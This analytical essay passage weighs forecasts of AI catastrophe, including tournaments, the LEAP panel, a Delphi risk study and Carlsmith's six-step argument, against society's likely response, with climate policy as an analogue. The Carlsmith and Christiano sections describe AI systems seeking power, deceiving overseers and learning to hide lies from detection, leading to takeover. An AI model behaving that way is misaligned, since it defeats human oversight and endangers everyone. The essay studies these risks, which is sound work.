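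The teams' written summaries include arguments about whether society would manage AI risk. Some participants expected regulation to work, and expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because handing over control would look risky. Others expected regulation to fail and people to hand over control because it would be much more efficient. They also thought safety work might get too little money, partly because the dangers sound strange. An extinction forecast, like an answer to the AI Impacts survey, combines these judgements about society with judgements about the technology.

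The two groups agreed more on which risks to prioritize than on how likely those risks were. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%).

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

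A tournament normally scores forecasts once the outcome is known, but it cannot pay participants in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100, and it could not pay anyone after an extinction. Even a known outcome would do little to show which group's forecast was better. The superforecasters' median implies a 97.87% chance of reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe, and the AI experts' median implies 88%. If the century ends without one, that will favour the superforecasters' figure by a factor of only 0.9787 / 0.88 = 1.11.

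For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. They scored higher the closer these predictions came to the groups' actual forecasts. The idea is that careful people working on the same question will tend towards the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to try hard to find the right one. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the method has done as well as ordinary scoring in some settings where researchers could check it, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies.

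They point out that this assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that there is no easier way to predict what others will say. They doubt the first assumption for AI extinction because there is so little evidence to find, even with extra effort. The second has become weaker since the institute published its median forecasts. A participant in a future tournament could start from 0.38% and 3%, adjust them slightly and expect a good score. Forecasts might then converge without anyone having learned more about the risk.

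In 2022, the people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100 and 1.82% for catastrophe. The top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24% and 3%. If reciprocal scores indicate accuracy, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates, but the evidence is thin, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know their colleagues.

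### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's questions were about the next few years, and 38 of the 172 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

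Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The next table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
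| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of two to four. Together, the four would favour it by a factor of about 65 if they were independent, but they all depend on how fast language models improved, so the combined evidence is much weaker. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds a similar pattern over the following period. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

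The superforecasters' 2022 risk estimates are therefore probably too low by their own reasoning, but the size of the error can be bounded. Their extinction estimate was about 4.4 times as high when they assumed AGI by 2070, so even certainty about AGI by then would have raised it only from 0.38% to about 1.7%. The same assumption tripled the experts' estimate.

The institute also tested whether short-run accuracy correlated with beliefs about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so participants' overall records are of almost no help in choosing between 2.13% and 12%. This is partly because 38 questions are a small sample, and the institute expects to learn more when another set resolves in 2030. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress, which makes them a poor test of whether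 someone can predict how governments will respond to AI.

### Whether a track record can expose exaggerated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a longer record wouldn't reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks, which they call "empirically undetectable". They base this on two imaginary forecasters. F always states the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. F and G answer different questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

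Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score on a question is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a hundred million questions under this rule leaves out constants, and including them makes it larger. Let ε be G's minimum forecast, 0.01.

- F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a share ε of the total. On those, F's expected advantage averages about ε/4. Over all questions, it is ε²/4 = 0.000025 per question.
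- The score on one question has a variance of 0.25 (they put it at about 0.1). If each forecaster answers N questions, the difference between their average scores has a variance of 0.25/N + 0.25/N = 0.5/N.
- For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the expected advantage must equal 1.645 standard deviations. Solving 0.000025 = 1.645 × √(0.5/N) gives N of about 2 billion.

Nearly all of these questions are needed to overcome luck in which questions each forecaster got. In a real tournament, everyone can answer the same questions, which removes that luck, and F and G tie whenever the true probability is above 1%. The variance of the difference between their scores on a question then falls from 0.5 to about ε²/4, the same number as the expected advantage. The required number of questions becomes N = 1.645² / 0.000025, or about 100,000. This is about 20,000 times fewer than before, but still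 about 600 times as many as the 2022 tournament asked.

The argument is weaker against a tournament designed to catch G. Only about 1,000 of those 100,000 questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest add nothing to the comparison, so an organiser who asked only about such unlikely events would need roughly 1,000 questions. Larger exaggerations would take fewer questions to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If the 1% were right, about three of 300 unrelated events should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

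Ordinary track records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tail risks, but a test designed for that purpose might. The test would be hard to construct because it would need hundreds of unlikely, independent events with short deadlines. It would also show only whether the forecaster exaggerates small risks in general. Narayanan and Kapoor would still object that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike any other event for the result to apply to it.

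They also suspect that the logarithmic rule encourages high estimates. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, but almost no penalty to one who assigns 1% to something that doesn't. Someone unsure of the true risk therefore does best to report the average of the values they consider possible, which can be far above the middle one. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the average is also the probability they should use when deciding what to do. For example, if they think the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, they should act on a probability of about 5%.

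### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In the institute's current project, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions in regular waves over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the early results. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts would therefore remain very unsure even if they all agreed.

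In an early question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists to predict what share of the panel would judge in 2030 that a given scenario came closest to reality. It first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected both its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose one of the scenarios. This figure is not the scenario's probability, because an expert could be certain both that 23% of the panel will choose it and that they will be wrong.

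The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, again defined as more than 10% of humans dying within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

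| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Combining these figures into an overall probability requires estimating how likely each scenario is. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a 30% chance and treated every other future as slow would get 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4% by 2100. The 23% from the earlier question can't be used as the probability of the rapid scenario, for the reason just given.

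Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid AI progress is dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether society would react before hundreds of millions of people had died. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow-progress scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

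The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause a smaller disaster, defined as an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the general public 35%. The superforecasters, who were much less worried than experts about catastrophe in 2022, were slightly more worried about these smaller events. Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. For the experts, this implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035 and 16% by 2031. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

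One question in the wave directly concerned society's response. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's first public release because of safety concerns by 2030. The experts' median was 25% for a restriction by 2028 and 75% for one by 2034. Panellists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and powers under the EU's AI Act that were to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

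On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count under the institute's rules because Anthropic had already released both models. The rule makes the question easy to settle, but the answer in 2030 could be "no" even if governments had intervened forcefully in other ways. A "yes" would require only one action by one government, which is far less than managing the hazard.

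The other risk questions were about democracy and cybercrime. If progress is rapid, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that three or more will. The median expert also expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

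A tenth wave followed from 16 June to 7 July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts also expect large gains from the rapid scenario, which carries five times the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress, and advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 with rapid progress, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. If these forecasts are right, a government that slows AI down gives up benefits its voters would notice to avoid a catastrophe that probably would not have happened. This makes management failure more likely than it would be if the danger were the only consideration.

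### Forecasting politics

Whether society will manage AI is largely a political question, and experts have a poor record of forecasting political outcomes. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that in the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed eminent analysts of the cold war disagreeing fundamentally about how it was going. He collected forecasts from many political and economic experts and compared them with what happened. In a 2005 book, he concluded that the specialists had been no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts, as Harford puts it. A specialist in AI policy who gives a 40% chance of management failure may understand the institutions very well, but Tetlock's result is a reason not to assume that this knowledge makes the estimate accurate.

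Tetlock's later work was more encouraging, since he found people who forecast much better than most. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Both ranges are under a year, so the study supports taking superforecasters seriously on whether a parliament will pass a particular AI law by next summer, but gives much less support to their views on how governments will behave around 2050.

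Researchers can correct political forecasts once enough of them have resolved. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives political experts' median forecasts for six events alongside a calibrated version of each. Forecasts of advanced AI can't yet be corrected this way because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes, the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

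Forecasts can't be corrected against outcomes when the question is vague. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* asked more than 350 experts how coherent AI governance will be in 2035, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 29, and more than 80% gave a score below 50. This is one of the few direct forecasts of governance, and it is pessimistic. But the score isn't a probability, and no event in 2035 could show whether 29 was right. Governance could also be incoherent and still prevent a catastrophe, for example if the few countries with dangerous systems each controlled them well.

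AI systems may soon make good political forecasts cheap. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems in the summer 2026 round of a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. However, P(F | H), the probability of management failure given the hazard, is a conditional probability. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Researchers expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind the best human forecasters.

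Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. Suppose governments restrict AI mainly after seeing frightening evidence. Restrictions would then be concentrated in the most dangerous futures, so catastrophe could be more likely in futures with restrictions than in futures without them, even if every restriction reduced the risk. In that case, accurate conditional forecasts would make the restrictions look harmful.

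## Estimates that separate the danger from society's response

Some researchers separate the danger of AI from people's response to it by asking experts to judge the same harm twice, once assuming society makes an extra effort to prevent it and once assuming it doesn't. Others divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate how likely each one is, which shows where companies or governments might still intervene.

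### The Delphi study's two scenarios

Alexander Saeri and colleagues compared two scenarios in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in June 2026. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people rating each one ranged from 34 to 163. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once for each scenario:

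- Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures aimed at AI.
- Under pragmatic mitigations, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five, and no risk fell below 5%. These are some of the individual figures:

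| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

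The gap between the columns measures how much the experts think mitigation would help, not how likely mitigation is. If q is the chance that society makes the pragmatic effort, and every future fits one of the two scenarios, the overall probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is 12% × q + 21.5% × (1 − q). Two people could therefore give identical answers to the questionnaire and still differ on the overall probability, which is 13.9% for someone who thinks the effort has an 80% chance and 19.6% for someone who gives it 20%.

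The experts' answers would have been enough to calculate q if they had also given a forecast with no scenario attached. If that forecast had been 18%, for example, q would be (21.5 − 18) / (21.5 − 12), or about 37%.

The list of risks includes "governance failure", meaning regulation and oversight that fail to keep up with AI. The experts gave it about a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. This is different from the chance that governance fails, because an expert who was certain that governance would fall behind could still have answered 14%.

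The gap also roughly measures what mitigation would achieve. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly because they feared that a specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number they couldn't interpret. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work. The largest reductions were for risks that started high, which may mean that those risks are easier to reduce, that work on them is already under way, or only that higher estimates leave more room for reduction.

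### Do the Delphi answers fit together?

If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Using the higher published figures for the five most severe risks, and 5% for each of the six below the line, raises this to about 93%. With pragmatic mitigations, the same method gives about 80%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading, because they didn't ask about the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. The calculation is still useful as a test. If 85% seems far too high for a five-year period, the risks overlap heavily, the experts read "catastrophic" loosely, or they overstated the individual probabilities.

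The risks certainly overlap to some extent. Suppose competition leads a company to release an unsafe model, regulators miss the problem, and criminals use the model to shut down several countries' power grids. That one disaster could be counted under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. But the overlap would have to be very large to explain the figures by itself. The 24 probabilities add up to at least 2.5, so on average at least two and a half of the risks should cause a catastrophe by 2030. If the chance of any catastrophe is 50%, an average of at least five risks must cause it in the futures where one happens. If the chance is 25%, the average rises to ten. Five seems possible for a list with so many related entries, but ten out of 24 is hard to believe when the list also includes environmental harm and false information.

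The definition of "catastrophic" probably explains much of the rest. A financial loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output, was enough to reach the top level. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, according to figures Carlsmith cites, so a single AI-related loss on that scale would qualify. The severity scale describes losses of $100 billion or more as "economic collapse", so experts who went by the label were judging a very different event from those who went by the number. Anyone who added up losses over the five years would have reached the threshold at $20 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues had first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

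Experts could also assign the top level to intangible harms, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" or a total surveillance state. These are far worse than a $100 billion loss, and Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They are also difficult to observe, so two experts could watch power concentrate in a few AI companies and disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened.

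The experts may have overstated the risks as well. All of them specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and each rated only their own areas, where people tend to be most worried. No expert had to give 24 consistent answers. The published figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, for example, the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. The forecasting panel that gave a median of 62% for a major harm event by 2050 implied only about 16% by 2031, although 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage would have counted. That 16% is lower than the Delphi experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, a range wide enough to include an estimate of 2%.

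These problems affect the individual probabilities more than the comparison between scenarios. If experts doubled every probability in both scenarios, the ratio between the two would stay the same. For the risks in the table, the experts' probabilities of catastrophe are about 40% to 60% lower with pragmatic mitigations, which is fair evidence that they expect moderate effort to cut each risk roughly in half. The chance of at least one catastrophe wouldn't necessarily halve, though. It would fall only from 93% to 80% if the risks were independent, and from 21.5% to 12% if they overlapped completely.

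On these figures, a government that did everything in the pragmatic scenario would still leave half the danger, which is substantial. Someone who defines failure by results, rather than by whether governments respond, should therefore put its probability above the chance that governments do nothing new.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In a 2021 report written while he was at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and people will permanently lose control. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand what they would gain from power. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

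| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Where society could change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | Hardly at all, since he relies on forecasts of AI progress |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Hardly at all, since this depends on how useful they are |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Regulation, liability and public anger make unsafe versions less attractive |
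| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Companies and governments act on earlier, smaller failures |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% | Governments contain the systems after the damage |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Not at all, since this is a judgement about value |

Carlsmith's numbers give different estimates of management failure depending on which steps count as failure. If the hazard consists of the first three steps and failure means letting AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, the three-factor identity uses 21% for the hazard, 65% for failure given the hazard, and 38% for catastrophe given both. If failure instead means that people permanently lose power, its probability given the same hazard is 0.65 × 0.40, or 26%. If the third step also belongs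 to society's response, because better rules could stop companies from deploying unsafe systems, the probability of losing power given the first two steps is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or about 10%.

None of these figures completely isolates society's response. Governments could prevent the fourth step by reacting well to earlier incidents, but it could also fail to happen because the systems had limited abilities or pursued only short-term goals. Carlsmith gives both reasons but doesn't divide the remaining 35% between them.

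He expects "warning shots", cases where people catch fairly weak systems trying to deceive them or gain unauthorised access. He gives three reasons why these may not be enough. Developers might fix the visible behaviour and leave its cause, for example by penalising lies in a way that teaches a system to tell only lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so warnings may become rarer even if the problem is getting worse. And some companies or states may understand the danger and continue anyway, which puts pressure on more careful competitors.

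Carlsmith also thinks that bad incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. He notes that people have held back from human cloning, and that countries like the United States held back from nuclear power after serious accidents. By the time dangerous systems exist, people may also have much better defences, some using AI. These are his reasons for giving the fifth step only 40%, even in a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage. He expects correction to be hardest if AI capabilities increase very quickly, because governments would have little time to learn from one failure before facing a larger one.

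Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in a note of May 2022 but left the six probabilities unchanged. A faster timeline can't account for the whole increase, because the product would be only 7.9% even if the first step were certain. He must also have become more worried about at least one later step or about paths that the six steps don't cover. The note doesn't show whether he had lost confidence in the technology or in society.

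### Does multiplying steps make the answer too low?

Critics of this method, including Yudkowsky, argue that dividing an event into enough steps can make almost any event look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which itself multiplies many factors, gives a well-known example from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver suggested that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages, each with a 50% chance, which multiply to 1.6%. But a candidate who has survived five stages has shown unusual strength, so his chance at the sixth should be well above half. If Trump had a 50% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at each later one, his overall chance would be 16%, about ten times as high.

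The same thing can happen with society's response to AI. Suppose the world has reached Carlsmith's third step, and AI is equally likely to progress quickly or slowly from there. If it progresses quickly, the fourth and fifth steps each have a 90% chance of happening. If it progresses slowly, they each have a 20% chance. The probability of both steps is then (0.9² + 0.2²) / 2, or 42.5%. Each step has an average probability of 55%, and multiplying those averages would give only 30%. That estimate is too low because it ignores that the fourth step, a trillion dollars of damage, would be strong evidence that AI is progressing quickly, in which case the fifth step is much more likely.

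Carlsmith tries to correct for the bias from splitting his argument into six steps by restating it in three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he already knew his six-step answer and adjusted the new numbers to be consistent with it. He also doubts that the exercise removes much of the bias. A better test would give the three-step version to one group of people and the six-step version to another.

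His other replies are stronger. An estimate with few steps can hide conditions that must all hold, so using fewer steps isn't automatically more accurate. A bias in one method also doesn't show that guessing the final number directly is better. Separate steps also help with the present question, because a reader who disagrees with Carlsmith about governments can change the fourth and fifth probabilities and keep the rest. Raising both to 80% would give a final estimate of about 12.6%.

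Some of the missing probability comes from outcomes outside the six steps. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that multiplying one general set of factors hides differences between the ways a catastrophe could happen. They add a separate term for existential outcomes that don't involve the specified catastrophe, such as people gradually and permanently losing power. A gradual loss might never involve a trillion dollars of damage, so Carlsmith's fourth step could miss it. Carlsmith suggests adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his premises, but he excludes cases where AI helps some humans take power from others.

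The whole list of steps could also be mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the general point that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is therefore

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe | sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe | flawed)

If a reader thinks the argument behind Carlsmith's 5% estimate has an 80% chance of being sound, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is flawed, the estimate becomes 8%. If the reader puts that chance at zero instead, the estimate becomes 4%. An estimate of one in a billion is much more sensitive to possible flaws. If its argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and catastrophe had a 1% chance in that case, the danger would be about ten thousand times larger than the estimate.

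Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also make the future look too dangerous. Suppose an analyst lists four things governments must do to manage AI: notice the danger, agree on rules, pass them and enforce them. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, governments have a 41% chance of succeeding and a 59% chance of failing. But governments that have noticed the danger and agreed on rules may be unusually serious about it. If 90% is a better figure for each step, the chance of failure falls to 34%. Multiplying steps biases the estimate against whatever outcome the steps lead to, whether that is catastrophe or successful management.

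Carlsmith's uncertainty is larger than most of these corrections. When he used low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also says that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, which may have pushed his estimate up.

### Ord and Christiano

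In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at about one in ten. This figure allows for the efforts he expects humanity to make as the danger grows. He wrote that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and spending would stay the same.

Ord's one in ten allows for society's response, so it measures something different from the Delphi study's business-as-usual column. It is closer to Carlsmith's 5%, which also allows for a response, although Ord covers a longer period and a wider range of paths. Readers can change the response assumed in Carlsmith's estimate through his fourth and fifth steps, but they can't remove it from Ord's. Someone who trusts governments less than Ord does should arrive at a higher number, but can't work out from his estimate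 how much higher.

Christiano's 2023 figures separate different kinds of bad outcome. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks down his 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI:

- AI systems take over: 22%. This includes 7% for cases where the first powerful systems don't take over but build smarter ones that eventually do.
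- Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism: 9%.
- Humanity damages its future in some other way: 15%, the remainder.

So takeover accounts for less than half of the danger he saw. A government that kept every AI system under control could still fail through war, terrorism or irreversible bad decisions. An estimate limited to power-seeking AI excludes these failures.

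Christiano had become more alarmed by September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees OpenAI. He saw a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* quotes a conditional claim from the same statement: if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and most people could then die.

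The statement contains no probability, so it doesn't show how far his estimate had moved from 22%, but it does show how his reasoning had changed. He now thought AI systems might soon automate AI research, which would leave much less time to respond, and he saw recent incidents as evidence that AI systems might really work against human control.

Christiano gave rough numbers two months later, in a series of public lectures. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he compares the chance of takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. The earlier 22% allowed for efforts to prevent a takeover, while the coin flip assumes the fastest possible development,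 so the second figure doesn't update the first. He also says no reference class exists for such an event, so any number is a subjective opinion.

In an interview the same month, he said that the risk for the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed (quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi, 2026).

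Christiano's two statements are almost enough to work out how likely he thinks caution is. Suppose his overall figure is 10%, and that the risk would be 20% if developers went at full speed and 5% if they were careful. He would then have to put the chance of full speed at one in three, because 1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 5% = 10%. But the 20% and the 5% are invented for this example. If the risk under careful development were 8% instead, the chance of full speed would be only one in six.

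## Climate policy as a historical analogue

Climate change is a natural case to compare with AI because scientists warned of the harm long before most of it occurred, and governments accepted in a treaty that they had to prevent it. It is also unusually well measured. Every year, several teams estimate how much greenhouse gas the world emits and how much warming existing policies would allow, so analysts can calculate how far the response falls short.

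### From the first warnings to 2026

In 1979, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide (CO2) would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The foreword to the Charney report warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting too long. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published its first report, which stated with certainty that human emissions were raising greenhouse gas concentrations and that this would warm the Earth's surface.

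Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. They promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but accepted no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, averaging about 5% below 1990 emissions, but only for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, with each government choosing its own contribution.

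| Year | Event | Years since Charney | Years since first IPCC report | CO2 from fossil fuels that year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 0 | – | About 20 |
| 1990 | First IPCC report | 11 | 0 | About 23 |
| 1992 | UN climate convention | 13 | 2 | About 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 18 | 7 | About 24 |
| 2005 | Kyoto takes effect | 26 | 15 | About 30 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 36 | 25 | About 35 |
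| 2026 | Latest projection | 47 | 36 | 38.2 |

The 2026 figure comes from Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Fossil emissions were about 9 billion tonnes in 1960. Ritchie and Rosado (2026) point out in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* that emissions have not yet peaked or begun a consistent decline. The delay therefore continues 47 years after Charney.

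The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report compares countries' pledges and policies with the Paris goals. The October 2026 edition estimated total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2, 0.1 billion less than in 2024. That drop is far smaller than the estimate's uncertainty of 5.5 billion tonnes, reported in Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's warming projections, and LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* reports the November projections of Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project.

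| Assumption about governments | Warming by 2100, UNEP | Warming by 2100, Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| They keep their current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| They also meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| They also meet all their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

UNEP now considers it impossible to limit warming to 1.5°C without overshooting by more than 0.1°C. On the best path it examined, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has a roughly even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

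### Scoring the response

Climate policy is at least late, and whether it is also inadequate depends on the standard used. To follow UNEP's best path, the world would have to cut emissions from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. If countries kept all their latest pledges, emissions would fall by 5% to 8% by 2030 and 11% to 15% by 2035. That is less than half of the cut needed by 2030 and at most a third of the cut needed by 2035, and countries aren't on course to keep the pledges.

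The harm from climate change is already large. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026), the climate scientist Michael Mann says that another tenth of a degree of warming would cost the global economy about $1.2 trillion. The experts in the Delphi study could count a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so this loss would be about twelve times their threshold, but it would not count in a survey about human extinction.

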